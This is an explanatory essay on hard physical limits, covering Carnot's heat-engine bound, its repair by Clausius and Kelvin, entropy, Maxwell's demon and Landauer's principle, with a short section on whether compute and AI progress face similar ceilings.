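# Physical limits as precedents for bounds on technology and AI: Carnot efficiency, entropy, the speed of light and Shannon capacity

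## What a hard limit on technology is

A hard limit on a technology is a value of some quantity that no device can pass, however good its design, given stated assumptions. Most engineering obstacles, such as leaking valves, softening metals and a shortage of money, can be overcome with a better design or a bigger budget.

Between 1824 and 1948, physicists and engineers proved hard limits on the work an engine can draw from heat, the direction in which physical processes run, the speed of a signal, and the rate at which a noisy line can carry information. The first came from Sadi Carnot, a French army engineer. In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824), he asked whether improvements to the steam engine could go on indefinitely or had a limit "which the nature of things will not allow to be passed". He concluded that there is a limit, and that it depends only on the temperatures between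 which the engine works. People now cite results like these as precedents when they argue about whether progress in computers and artificial intelligence has a ceiling, and how far off it is.

### Engines before Carnot

Mine owners paid for coal, so they judged an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it raised by one foot for each bushel of coal. In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton found that fifteen engines at Newcastle had an average duty of 5.59 million, according to *A treatise on the Cornish pumping engine*, by the engineer William Pole. James Watt then cut the fuel bill by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which let the main cylinder stay hot. His firm charged for its engines by the coal they saved, which required a baseline. In 1778 a committee tested two old engines at the Poldice mine in Cornwall, which had a duty of about seven million. Watt's engines averaged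 17 to 20 million, according to Pole.

This measurement was good enough to rank engines and settle bills, but nobody could tell from it whether 20 million was close to the best possible or a tiny fraction of it. David Jordan's *Limit Thinking* (Asimov Press, 2025) gives the answer in modern terms. Newcomen's engine of 1712 had an efficiency of about 0.5 percent, and Watt's about 2.5 percent. Jordan says the inventors did not know this because no one had yet imagined a theoretical limit. That goes a little too far, since Carnot himself wrote that people had "often" raised the question of a limit, and his father Lazare had published a general theory of when machines waste the least power in 1783. The inventors also did not know how much work a given amount of heat is equivalent to, which they needed to state an efficiency in percent.

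Still, a general theory of heat engines was an unusual goal. Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, compares Sadi Carnot's book with the standard English manual, Thomas Tredgold's *The Steam Engine* of 1827. Tredgold described the engine part by part, tabulated the properties of water, alcohol, ether, turpentine and other fluids, and concluded that water was best. Carnot had argued three years earlier that the choice of fluid does not affect an engine's maximum efficiency. Norton thinks Carnot took the ambition from his father, Lazare, who had sought a single theory of all machines that transmit mechanical power.

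Engineers who had no derived limit could also assume a false one. From 1811 the Cornish mines published monthly figures for their engines, and their engineers greatly raised duty by using high-pressure steam and letting it expand in the cylinder. They had no theory to explain why this worked. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* describes how they extrapolated from the best-performing engines and made small changes by trial and error. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer rejected the results, writing that duty at more than double that of the best Watt engine was "surpassing the limits Nature has assigned steam to perform". The Cornish lead was real. Palmer based his objection on the caloric theory, which treated heat as an indestructible fluid. Yet Carnot had used the same theory to argue that a wider range of temperature yields more work, which is a reason to expect a gain from hotter,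 high-pressure steam. Few people had read Carnot's book, which "escaped notice at the time", as Robert Thurston wrote in his introduction to the English edition, *Reflections on the motive power of heat*.

### The ban on perpetual motion

Carnot built on an older prohibition, the one against perpetual motion. A perpetual motion machine here means a device that does work forever without fuel or any other source of energy. *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man* (Jenkins, 2013) traces the idea to the Indian astronomer Bhāskara II, who in the 12th century proposed a wheel that shifting weights would keep off balance. Europeans tried versions of it for centuries. None worked, and early modern scientists began to suspect that such a machine was impossible.

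They then began to reason from this suspicion. In the late 16th century the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin worked out the forces on a weight resting on a slope by assuming that gravity cannot drive perpetual motion. He considered a closed loop of chain hung over a ridge with one steep side and one gentle side. If either side pulled harder than the other, the chain would circulate forever, so the two must balance, even though more chain lies on the gentle slope. From this, Stevin correctly derived the ratio of the forces from the lengths of the slopes.

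The prohibition on perpetual motion depended on mechanics, which was still unsettled in 1700. Willem 's Gravesande, a professor at Leiden, once argued that gravity could drive a perpetual motion. A falling body's speed grows with the square root of the height, so a fall of four feet gives only twice the speed of a fall of one foot. If the conserved "force" of a moving body were mass times speed, a weight that fell one foot four times in a row would supply one unit of force each time, or four in total. Raising it back four feet would take only two, leaving a surplus of two units every round. 's Gravesande then dropped weights into soft clay, found that the depth of the dent was proportional to the height of the fall, and concluded that the conserved quantity is proportional to the square of the speed. Raising the weight would then take all four units, leaving no surplus. He withdrew the argument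 in 1722.

's Gravesande did not withdraw his support for Councillor Orffyreus, a German inventor whose covered wheel had kept turning for weeks in a sealed room. Leibniz had also recommended the wheel, although he had called gravity-powered perpetual motion absurd in his own disputes. In 1727 the inventor's maid revealed that members of the household had turned it from the next room. 's Gravesande replied that he paid little attention to "what a servant can say about machines". Jenkins treats the affair as plain fraud. When something appears to violate a limit, as the wheel did, the first thing to look for is an input that nobody counted.

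On 3 May 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris voted to stop receiving or examining papers on squaring the circle, the problem of constructing a square with exactly the area of a given circle. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, writes that the ban also covered perpetual motion and the trisection of the angle. The Academy's recorded reasons were mostly about circle squarers, who had sent in more than three hundred papers since 1686. Examining the papers took a great deal of time, and no refutation ever persuaded an author. Nobody had yet proved that squaring the circle was impossible, and the proof came a century later. The Academy kept to its policy on perpetual motion. In 1852 Scientific American's *Perpetual Motion* reported that an American consul had asked the Academy about a prize and been told that there was none and that the Academy had a rule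 against considering the subject.

When Carnot called perpetual motion "inadmissible" in 1824, his argument fell well short of a proof. He reasoned in a footnote that heat and electricity are presumably motions of some kind and so obey the laws of mechanics, and that every attempt had failed, including those with the new electric batteries, which always ran down. The conservation of energy, now the basis for ruling out perpetual motion, was not yet an established law.

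This kind of ban also contains no number. It rules out getting work from nothing, but it doesn't set a limit on how much work a bushel of coal might do.

### The parts of a limit claim

To get from a prohibition to a number takes several ingredients, and Carnot was unusually careful in laying them out.

Carnot defined "motive power" as something anyone could measure, a weight multiplied by the height to which the engine raised it. He wrote that the question of a limit makes sense only for a given quantity of heat and a given difference of temperature, since otherwise one can always get more work by burning more coal. In many disputes about limits, one side claims to have broken a limit by using a resource that the original claim held fixed. Both sides are right, because they are assuming different resources.

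The derivation of a limit also rests on assumptions. Carnot excluded chemical reactions inside the engine. He also acknowledged tacitly assuming that a body which goes through a series of changes and returns to its original state has given out exactly as much heat as it took in. This was wrong, because an engine turns some of its heat into work. The bound survived the correction, but later physicists had to supply a new premise to support it. An error in the assumptions is therefore a reason to redo the derivation, which may or may not change the bound.

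The derivation is easiest to follow with water instead of heat, as in Norton's version, which builds on Carnot's own comparison with a waterfall. Suppose a water wheel wastes no energy and can run backwards as a pump. A tonne of water falling ten metres through it yields work *W*, and the same work lifts a tonne of water ten metres. Now suppose a superior wheel draws *W* + *x* from the same fall. If it drives the reversible wheel backwards, the water returns to the top with *x* left over, and the pair can repeat this forever. That would be perpetual motion, so the superior wheel cannot exist. The argument doesn't depend on the design of the paddles, buckets or bearings, so it also applies to wheels that nobody has thought of yet. For water, the maximum work is the weight times the height of the fall, or about 98,000 joules here.

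The last part is whether the bound is attainable, meaning that real or ideal devices can approach it as closely as one likes. Carnot's bound is attainable in this sense. An engine reaches the maximum when heat never passes directly between bodies at different temperatures. Heat needs some temperature difference to flow at all, but the designer may make it "as slight as we please". The engine then runs slowly, because heat crosses a tiny difference very slowly. Other bounds are true but nearly useless because they are so far from what can be achieved. For example, no sprinter will ever run 100 metres in less than about a third of a microsecond, the time light takes to cover that distance.

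### Four kinds of limit

People use the word "limit" for claims with very different support behind them, and four cases are worth separating.

A law-based limit follows from a law of nature and holds for every design. Carnot's bound on heat engines is the standard example. Beating it would mean overturning the underlying law and everything else physicists have derived from that law.

A model-based limit is proved within a mathematical model and applies only where that model fits. Claude Shannon's 1948 limit on error-free communication is a theorem about a channel with specified noise, so the limit changes if the channel does. In biology, one such model turned out not to fit. According to Asimov Press, biochemists believed that diffusion capped how fast molecules could find each other, until measurements in the early 1970s showed some proteins finding their targets on DNA faster than the cap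 allowed. The mathematics was correct for molecules wandering in three dimensions, but these proteins spend part of the search sliding along the DNA strand.

A design ceiling is the best that one kind of device can do, and another kind may exceed it. A suction pump at the top of a well cannot raise water more than about ten metres, because air pressure lifts the water and cannot support a taller column. This limit follows from physics, but it applies only to suction pumps. A pump at the bottom of the well pushes the water up and can raise it higher.

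A fitted plateau is a ceiling that someone reads off a curve of past progress. It has the least support because it isn't derived from anything. Nuvolari shows that the duty of Cornish engines rose steeply from 1811 until about 1846, then ran into diminishing returns. An observer in 1860 could have taken the top of that curve for the limit of steam, or of heat engines generally. But Rudolf Diesel's engine, which he designed with Carnot's theory in mind, reached 26 percent efficiency in its 1897 test, roughly ten times the efficiency of Watt's engine.

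All four look the same to people working in a field that has stopped improving. In 1838, Palmer thought he was defending a law of nature, but at most he was defending a limit on Watt's type of engine.

### Compute, and the question of remaining room

Applying these distinctions to AI requires a few terms. "AI model" now usually means a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical values. Developers train it by running it on data, such as text with the next word hidden, and adjusting the values slightly after each batch so that its predictions improve. People usually measure the size of a training run by the amount of arithmetic it takes, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers in floating-point format, which is how computers store numbers with a fractional part. The totals are so large that people count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example,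 a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is one order of magnitude bigger than a run of 10²⁵.

In addition to gains from hardware, researchers find methods that get the same result with less arithmetic. Effective compute combines the two. If *C* is the number of FLOP in a run and *A* is the gain from better algorithms relative to an older baseline, effective compute is *C* × *A*. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as the baseline counts as 10²⁷. The figure is less well defined than a FLOP count because it depends on the baseline and on the task used to measure the gain.

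Forecasters care how much room remains below a ceiling because exponential growth uses it up at a steady rate in orders of magnitude. With *R* orders of magnitude left and growth of *g* orders of magnitude a year, the ceiling is *R*/*g* years away. In a hypothetical case with six orders of magnitude left and growth of one a year, that is six years. If the ceiling were a thousand times higher, growth would reach it only three years later, so even a crude estimate can be useful. A ceiling twenty orders of magnitude away, however, has very little bearing on the next decade.

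This reasoning lacks an agreed unit for what an AI system accomplishes, whereas Carnot could state an engine's output as a weight raised to a height. FLOP, including effective FLOP, are closer to a measure of input, like the amount of coal an engine burns. A proof that computers can do only so many operations per joule would therefore bound an input. To derive a bound on capability from it, one would also need to know how much capability the best possible algorithm could get from each operation.

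## Carnot's bound on heat engines

A heat engine takes in heat and uses it to do work. In 1824 nearly all heat engines were steam engines, and Carnot began by observing that in every steam engine, heat enters at the boiler and leaves at the condenser, where cold water turns the spent steam back into liquid. He thought the cold end mattered as much as the hot one. If everything around us were as hot as our furnaces, he pointed out, nothing could condense the steam, and the heat "would be useless".

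Carnot pictured heat as falling from a hot body to a cold one, as water falls from a high reservoir to a low one. How much work can an engine get from a fixed amount of heat falling from 100°C to 0°C? Does the answer depend on whether the engine runs on steam, alcohol vapour or air?

### The cycle and its reversal

Carnot first tried to prove his answer with steam, but he noticed a flaw in the proof. The condensed water is cold, and the engine has to warm it again before the next stroke. If the furnace warms it directly, heat flows from a hot body to a cold one without doing any work. Carnot avoided this problem by supposing the two temperatures to be almost equal, and then gave a cleaner proof using air.

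Picture air in a cylinder with a piston, a hot body and a cold body, both large enough to stay at a constant temperature. The cycle has four steps:

1. Put the cylinder against the hot body and let the air push the piston out slowly. Expanding air tends to cool, so heat flows in and keeps it at the temperature of the hot body.
2. Take the hot body away and let the air go on expanding. With no heat coming in, it cools to the temperature of the cold body.
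3. Put the cylinder against the cold body and push the piston back in. Compressed air tends to warm up, so heat flows out.
4. Take the cold body away and keep pushing until the air is back at its original volume and temperature.

The air ends in the same state it started in. It was hotter, and therefore at higher pressure, when it pushed the piston out than when the piston came back in, so some work is left over.

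The cycle can run backwards because heat never crosses a noticeable temperature gap. In reverse, the engine becomes what we would now call a refrigerator, using the same amount of work as it produces running forwards to move heat from the cold body to the hot one.

The rest of the proof is the same as for water wheels. If an engine could get more work than Carnot's from the same heat falling between the same two bodies, part of that work could drive Carnot's engine backwards. The reversed engine would return all the heat to the hot body, with some work left over. Carnot ruled out this "unlimited creation of motive power", so no engine can get more work from the same heat than a reversible one. This applies to reversible engines too, so they are all equally efficient between the same two temperatures, whatever they are made of and whatever substance they use. Some inventors had proposed using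 alcohol because its vapour has a higher pressure than steam at the same temperature, but Carnot called the extra work they expected "imaginary".

Carnot checked this against published measurements of gases and vapours by calculating the work available when 1,000 units of heat fall through one degree. (One unit of heat warms a kilogram of water by 1°C, and one unit of work lifts a cubic metre of water by a metre.) Near 78°C he got 1.230 for alcohol vapour and 1.212 for steam. Near freezing he got 1.395 for air and 1.290 for steam. This match was worse, but he thought the difference was within the error of his data. For steam just below 100°C he got 1.112, which is within 3 percent of the modern value. He still wanted "new verifications" because he doubted the theory of heat behind his proof.

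### A false theory of heat and a father's machines

In the caloric theory, heat is an indestructible fluid, so all the heat that enters an engine has to come out again. The work must therefore come from the fall of heat from a hot body to a cold one, which makes the cold body part of the problem from the start. Norton calls Carnot's use of the theory a "fortuitous error". Someone who starts from the modern idea that an engine turns heat into work would naturally guess that the best engine converts all of it, and would see no particular need for a condenser. Besides caloric, Carnot needed little more than the ban on perpetual motion, and he did not need a law of energy conservation.

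The error did distort his estimate of how much engines could still improve. A kilogram of carbon gives off about 7,000 units of heat when it burns. He assumed a temperature fall of 1,000°C, guessed roughly how the work per degree changes at high temperatures, and calculated a maximum of 3,920 units of work. The best Cornish engines produced 195, about a twentieth of that.

In modern units, Carnot's maximum is 38 million joules, but the carbon releases only 29 million, so his ideal engine would have produced more energy than the fuel contained. He couldn't have detected this error from the caloric theory, because it treated heat and work as different things. The modern formula gives about 23 million joules for the same temperatures, which puts the Cornish engines at a twelfth of the maximum.

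In private notes, which Norton thinks he wrote before the book, Carnot asked whether heat might be a vibration of molecules, in which case it would be motive power in another form. In the book, he only hinted at this idea in a footnote.

Norton traces the idea of a reversible engine to Lazare Carnot's 1783 essay on machines. Lazare based his mechanics on hard bodies, which don't bounce when they collide and lose motion each time. A machine therefore wastes least when its parts never strike one another and all motion changes "by insensible degrees". He called movements that meet this condition "geometrical" and defined them as movements that can equally well run in reverse. He applied the same principle to water wheels, writing that if the water arrives without a shock and leaves with no motion left, the form of the machine "would be of little consequence".

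Sadi's theory is very close to Lazare's, with jumps in temperature in place of shocks. The analogy would have helped him because waste is much harder to see with heat. A hammer blow audibly loses some of its motion as noise, but there is no obvious loss when a hot plate warms a cold one. Later physics took perfectly elastic collisions as basic and did not build on Lazare's mechanics. His mechanics suited heat engines, though, because heat flow, like a collision between hard bodies, loses something that nobody can get back.

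The evidence for this influence is circumstantial. Sadi said his model was "a complete theory" of ordinary machines but didn't name its author, and his brother Hippolyte later noticed "touching analogies" between the thinking of father and son. Norton accepts that nobody can know whether Sadi would have reached his result without his father's example.

Norton also points out that a reversible process, taken literally, is a contradiction, because a system in perfect balance does not change. He resolves this by treating the ideal engine as the limit of a series of real ones, each a little closer to balance than the last. Such engines are slow, but slowness alone does not make a process reversible. A balloon can leak through a pinhole as slowly as you like, but the pressure inside is far higher than outside, so no small adjustment will make the air go back in.

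### Clausius and Kelvin repair the proof

In the 1840s the experimenter James Joule showed that friction produces heat in a fixed proportion to the work spent, which contradicted Carnot's assumption that heat is a conserved fluid. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, saw the conflict in 1849 but kept Carnot's assumption for the time being because abandoning it seemed to raise too many other difficulties.

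The German physicist Rudolf Clausius was less worried. In *On the Moving Force of Heat*, first published in German in 1850, he argued that Carnot's principle could hold without the added claim that "no heat is lost", and that an engine might consume part of the heat and pass the rest to the cold body.

That undermined Carnot's proof. In an example with made-up numbers, a reversible engine takes 100 joules from the hot body, does 16 joules of work and gives 84 to the cold body. A supposedly better engine takes 100, does 20 and gives up 80. If 16 of those 20 joules are used to run the reversible engine backwards, it takes 84 from the cold body and returns 100 to the hot one. The hot body has no net loss of heat, and the 4 joules of work left over come from the cold body. Energy is conserved, so Carnot's contradiction disappears. Thomson admitted in *On the Dynamical Theory of Heat* in 1851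 that the original demonstration "utterly fails".

Together, the two engines would do work just by cooling the coldest object around. Thomson took as a new axiom that this is impossible. He noted that otherwise a machine could keep doing work by cooling the sea or the earth until no heat remained in them.

Clausius derived a different absurdity. In his version, the better engine does only the 16 joules of work needed to drive the other one in reverse. It takes 80 joules from the hot body and gives 64 to the cold body, while the reversed engine takes 84 from the cold body and gives 100 to the hot one. The net effect is to move 20 joules from cold to hot with no other change. Clausius rejected this because heat everywhere tends to even out differences in temperature.

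Thomson found his proof before he knew of Clausius's, but he credited Clausius with being first and noted that each man's axiom follows from the other's. Both axioms are statements of what physicists now call the second law of thermodynamics, and neither follows from the conservation of energy. Thomson offered his as something "which I think will be generally admitted", and the evidence for it is that nobody has ever found an exception.

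The repaired proof also leads to a formula. If an engine takes in heat *Q*ₕ and rejects heat *Q*c, the work it does is the difference, and its efficiency is

η = (*Q*ₕ − *Q*c)/*Q*ₕ = 1 − *Q*c/*Q*ₕ.

For a reversible engine, the ratio *Q*c/*Q*ₕ depends only on the two temperatures. Thomson used this fact to define temperature itself. On his absolute scale, two temperatures stand in the same ratio as the heat a perfect engine rejects at one and takes in at the other, so that *T*c/*T*ₕ = *Q*c/*Q*ₕ. The highest possible efficiency is then

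η = 1 − *T*c/*T*ₕ.

This definition works only because every reversible engine gives the same ratio. That is a claim about the world, so the formula isn't true merely by definition. The scale also agrees with ordinary thermometers once their readings are measured from absolute zero. Thomson and Joule's experiments put the freezing point of water at 273.7 degrees above that zero, and the modern figure is 273.15. Adding 273 to a Celsius temperature converts it to kelvins for use in the formula.

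### Real engines beside the bound

An early steam engine with its boiler at 100°C (373 K) and its condenser at 40°C (313 K) could turn at most 1 − 313/373, or about 16 percent, of its heat into work. Watt's engine managed about 2.5 percent, less than a sixth of that bound. The comparison slightly understates the engine's efficiency, because the 2.5 percent counts all the heat in the coal, including what went up the chimney. Even a perfect engine would have wasted 84 percent of its heat at these temperatures, so an engineer could try to get closer to the bound or to raise it.

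The Cornish engineers did both. Carnot wrote that engines of his day seldom used steam hotter than about 160°C. With the condenser still at 40°C, the bound is about 28 percent. His figures imply that the best Cornish engines turned about 6.5 percent of the heat in the fuel into work, well above the 3 percent that MIT News gives for the best steam engines of the time.

Today's most efficient heat engines are combined-cycle power plants, which burn gas in a turbine and then use the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. Carnot suggested something very similar when he wrote that air might still be hot after doing its work in an engine, and that one could pass it around a steam boiler instead of throwing it away.

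Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant* gives the record efficiency as 64.18 percent, verified in May 2024 at the Keadby 2 station in England. If the burning gas enters the turbine at 1,900 K, a plausible figure for a large modern machine, and the surroundings are at 288 K, Carnot's formula gives a rough bound of 85 percent. The plant would then reach about three quarters of that bound.

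Earlier records were only slightly lower. Kellner (2016), in *Here's Why The Latest Guinness World Record Will Keep France Lit Up*, reported an efficiency of more than 62 percent at Bouchain in northern France, and GE (2018) announced 63.08 percent at Nishi-Nagoya in Japan.

| Year | Engine | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1712 | Newcomen's engine | about 0.5% |
| 1776 | Watt's engine | about 2.5% |
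| 1824 | Best Cornish engines, from Carnot's figures | about 6.5% |
| 1897 | Diesel's engine | 26% |
| 2016 | Bouchain | more than 62% |
| 2018 | Nishi-Nagoya | 63.08% |
| 2024 | Keadby 2 | 64.18% |

The Carnot limit depends on an engine's hot and cold temperatures, so a quoted limit is meaningful only alongside them. MIT News, using figures from 2010, compares gas-fired steam plants that are at least 40 percent efficient with a Carnot limit of about 51 percent. Keadby 2's efficiency is well above 51 percent, but this doesn't violate Carnot's bound, because the 51 percent limit was for a plant with a much cooler hot end.

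### Did knowing the limit speed up progress?

David Jordan argues in an essay for Asimov Press that calculations of this kind "often drive rapid progress", and heat engines are his leading example. He writes that efficiency rose by roughly two percentage points in the 65 years between Newcomen and Watt, and by about 23 in the 65 years after Carnot.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because Diesel's test came 73 years after Carnot's book, not 65. More importantly, measuring progress in percentage points understates the earlier gains relative to the later ones. Going from 0.5 to 2.5 percent efficiency adds only two points, but it cuts the coal bill by four fifths, which is what a mine owner would have cared about.

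Proportional growth is a fairer measure. Efficiency grew by about 2.5 percent a year from Newcomen to Watt, 2 percent from Watt to the Cornish engines of 1824, and 1.9 percent from those engines to Diesel's. These are rough figures from a handful of machines, and using an efficiency of 3 percent for 1824 instead of 6.5 percent would make growth after Carnot look much faster. Still, they show no clear acceleration.

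Hardly anyone read the book. Carnot had 600 copies printed at his own expense, and it got little attention until the engineer Émile Clapeyron took up its argument in 1834, two years after Carnot's death. *June 12, 1824*, a short history from the American Physical Society, says that engine builders got nothing practical out of the book at first. Meanwhile, the Cornish engineers were making their large gains without it.

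Diesel is much better evidence for Jordan. He cited Carnot's theory as the reason for his design, which used a far higher top temperature than steam engines did. But this benefit took about seventy years to arrive, and by then Clausius and Thomson had repaired the theory and engineers could learn it from others. I doubt the number alone would have helped him much.

He could use Carnot's account of how to approach the maximum, which was to get the working gas as hot as possible and then let it cool by expanding instead of by touching something colder.

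Carnot's bound can help engineers decide whether to keep improving an engine. Robert Jaffe, a physicist at MIT, gives the example of an engine that is 35 percent efficient. If the bound is 50 percent, further work may not be worth the effort, but if it is 80 percent, there is plenty left to gain. Knowing the bound doesn't ensure that people will pursue that gain, since they may have other priorities. *US energy agency finds gas power plants have become more efficient* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that American gas plants have improved since 2001, partly because of combined-cycle designs, while coal and petroleum plants have become slightly less efficient.

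### What the bound leaves free

Engineers can raise Carnot's limit on efficiency by making the hot end of an engine hotter, and most of the progress since Watt has depended on doing so. With the surroundings at 288 K, the maximum efficiency is 52 percent for a hot end at 600 K, 76 percent at 1,200 K and 88 percent at 2,400 K, so each doubling halves the share of heat that must be wasted. There is much less room to lower the temperature of the cold end, because an engine has to release its waste heat into a river or the air, and refrigerating the cold end would use at least as much work as it gained.

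Materials limit how hot the hot end can be. The pressure of steam in a boiler rises steeply with its temperature, and Carnot complained that boilers of his day often burst at only four to six atmospheres. He thought air more promising for high temperatures, partly because fuel can burn inside the air, with no boiler wall in between. Diesel engines and gas turbines work this way. Modern turbine blades survive the heat because engineers make them from special alloys and blow cooling air through them.

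Carnot's bound does not apply to fuel cells, because they turn a fuel's chemical energy directly into electricity without first making heat. Carnot's proof had excluded chemical reactions inside the engine. The second law still limits fuel cells, but it sets a different ceiling. A cell combining hydrogen and oxygen at room temperature can produce electricity equal to at most about 83 percent of the heat that burning the hydrogen would release.

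The bound also doesn't account for how fast an engine runs. An engine that reaches it runs infinitely slowly and so delivers no power. In 1975 the physicists F. L. Curzon and B. Ahlborn asked how efficient an engine is at maximum power.

A simplified version of their model has an ideal engine that receives its heat through a wall. Heat crosses the wall at a rate *K*(*T*ₕ − *x*), where *x* is the temperature on the engine's side and *K* measures how well the wall conducts. The engine turns a fraction 1 − *T*c/*x* of that heat into work, so its power is

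*P* = *K*(*T*ₕ − *x*)(1 − *T*c/*x*).

If *x* is close to *T*ₕ, the engine is very efficient but hardly any heat gets in. If *x* is close to *T*c, plenty of heat gets in and almost none of it becomes work. The power peaks in between, at *x* = √(*T*ₕ*T*c), where the efficiency is

η = 1 − √(*T*c/*T*ₕ).

Curzon and Ahlborn put a wall at both ends and got the same result. For a coal-fired plant working between 565°C and 25°C, their formula gives an efficiency of 40 percent, against a Carnot bound of 64 percent and a measured efficiency of 36 percent. The formula is much closer than Carnot's to the efficiency of real plants, but some plants exceed it. Another of their examples, a Canadian nuclear plant, had an efficiency of 30 percent where the formula gives 28. Keadby 2 also exceeds the 61 percent that the formula gives for the temperatures assumed above. The formula applies to an engine running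 at maximum power, and a plant's owner may well accept less power to save fuel.

Carnot's bound is also looser than necessary for engines that take in heat over a range of temperatures. Gabetti, Dolcini and Girolami (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Bound on Thermodynamic Efficiency and the Generalized Carnot's Theorem*, replace the two temperatures in Carnot's formula with averages, one for the heat going in and one for the heat coming out. They weight each temperature by entropy. For a reversible engine, this weight is the heat exchanged at that temperature divided by the temperature. With only two temperatures, the new bound reduces to Carnot's formula.

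If the compressed air in a plant like Keadby 2 is at 750 K when the fuel starts to burn and heats up steadily to 1,900 K, the weighted average temperature is about 1,240 K, and the bound drops from 85 percent to about 77 percent. On these assumptions, the plant already achieves more than four fifths of its bound and has less left to gain than the simple calculation suggested.

Gabetti and colleagues also derive a bound for engines that run at finite speed, based on the engine's internal state, its energy levels and how quickly they change. They tested it in simulations of a quantum dot, a tiny electronic device that can hold or release a single electron. When the controls had no noise, the dot met the new bound exactly at every speed. They point out that any two-level engine of this kind will do so, even if it is poorly designed. The bound is also less fixed than Carnot's, because it generally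 changes with how the engine is run. With one temperature twice the other, the dot approached Carnot's limit of 50 percent only when the cycle was very slow. When the cycle was too fast, the dot stopped working as an engine and consumed work instead of producing it.

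## Entropy, the second law and the cost of erasing a bit

In 1865 Clausius introduced a quantity that measures what is lost when heat passes straight from a hot body to a cold one, and named it entropy. If a body takes in a small amount of heat d*Q* reversibly at absolute temperature *T*, its entropy *S* changes by

d*S* = d*Q*/*T*,

and heat that leaves the body counts as negative.

Suppose 1,000 joules leak from a body at 400 K to one at 300 K, both large enough that their temperatures stay constant. The hot body loses 1,000/400 = 2.50 joules per kelvin (J/K) of entropy and the cold body gains 1,000/300 = 3.33 J/K, so the total rises by 0.83 J/K. A Carnot engine between the same bodies would have turned a quarter of the heat, 250 joules, into work and passed the other 750 to the cold body. The cold body would then have gained only 750/300 = 2.50 J/K, leaving the total unchanged. The leak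 produces no work, and the 250 joules of work lost equal the rise in entropy multiplied by the temperature of the cold body.

The more general form of the second law is that the total entropy of an isolated system never falls. Both earlier axioms follow from it. Heat that flowed unaided from a body at 300 K to one at 400 K would lower the total entropy, and so would an engine that did work only by cooling a single body. The general form also applies to batteries, chemical reactions and computer memories.

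### A law with exceptions

Clausius's definition gives no reason why entropy should rise. The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann found one in the 1870s by counting. The molecules of a gas can have an enormous number of arrangements that all look the same from outside, with the same volume, pressure and temperature. If *W* is that number, the entropy is

*S* = *k* ln *W*,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K, and ln is the natural logarithm. As the molecules move about, the gas almost always ends up in the condition that has the most arrangements. With 100 molecules in a box, the chance of finding them all in the left half is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. A litre of air has more than 10²² molecules.

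In 1876 Boltzmann's colleague Josef Loschmidt objected that the laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse. A gas that has just spread from half a box to the whole of it would retrace its path if the velocity of every molecule were reversed at the same instant. It would gather in the half where it started, and its entropy would fall. For every motion that raises entropy there is another that lowers it, so mechanics alone cannot prove that entropy always rises.

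Boltzmann accepted that such motions exist, but replied that the arrangements leading to them are a vanishing fraction of all those that look the same. This preserved the law in a weaker form, in which entropy almost never decreases. But the same counting applied to the past implies that entropy was probably higher yesterday than it is today. Physicists usually avoid this conclusion by assuming that the universe began with very low entropy, which doesn't follow from mechanics.

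*The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (Norton, 2025) uses a formula in which a system is exp(Δ*S*/*k*) times as likely to be in the final condition of a process as back in the initial one, where Δ*S* is the increase in entropy. For the 1,000-joule leak, that factor is a 1 followed by about 2.6 × 10²² zeros. For a process on the scale of single molecules that raises entropy by only 3*k*, it is about 20. The second law therefore holds reliably for any engine, but a molecule will often gain a little energy against the law by chance. A machine could exploit these gains only if something picked out the moments when they happen.

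### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

In 1867, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a way to violate the second law. Two chambers of gas start at the same temperature, and a tiny being operates a door between them. It lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones through the other. One chamber heats up, the other cools down, and a heat engine can run on the temperature difference. Maxwell wanted to show that the law is only statistical, but later physicists treated his "demon" as a machine whose flaw they had to find.

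In 1929 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule in a cylinder, surrounded by air at temperature *T*. His engine works as follows:

1. Slide a partition into the middle of the cylinder, trapping the molecule on one side.
2. Find out which side it is on.
3. Let the partition move like a piston and attach a weight to it, so that the molecule lifts the weight as it pushes the partition to the far end. The molecule replaces the energy it gives up by taking heat from the surroundings.
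4. Remove the partition, which restores the starting condition.

One molecule in a volume *V* exerts an average pressure of *kT*/*V*. As its volume doubles, the molecule does *kT* ln 2 of work, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. This is a tiny amount, but the engine could repeat the cycle forever and draw work from the air without a colder body, which Thomson's axiom forbids.

Szilard concluded that something in the cycle must raise entropy by at least *k* ln 2. Most readers took him to mean the measurement in step 2. Léon Brillouin and Dennis Gabor later supported this reading by calculating the energy of the light a demon would need to see the molecule. Their argument applies to demons that use light, but leaves open whether a demon could locate the molecule in some other way. The IBM physicist Charles Bennett points out that in Szilard's own mathematics, the increase occurs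 when the apparatus resets instead. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) suggests that Szilard cared less about where entropy increased than about showing that it did.

### Landauer's limit

Rolf Landauer, also at IBM, came to the problem from computers. *Information is Physical* compares it with the early study of steam engines, which sought limits "in a way that would anticipate all further inventions". In the 1950s engineers commonly assumed that every step of logic must dissipate about *kT* of energy, because a signal needs roughly that much to stand out from thermal noise. Landauer's 1961 paper, *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, pointed out that a signal's need for this energy doesn't show that the machine has to dissipate it.

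Landauer looked for an operation that must waste energy. He considered a particle that can sit in either of two wells separated by a barrier, with the left well representing 0 and the right well 1. The operation "restore to one" must leave the particle on the right wherever it began. If you know it is already there, you do nothing. If you know it is on the left, you push it over the barrier and recover the energy by slowing it on the way down. Neither routine wastes energy, but a computer has to apply the same routine whether the bit is 0 or 1.

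Landauer showed that without friction, no single push can bring the particle to rest on the right from either side. If one could, running the motion backwards would take the particle from one starting condition to two different outcomes, which mechanics rules out. With friction, a strong enough push followed by damping works from either side, but the friction produces heat.

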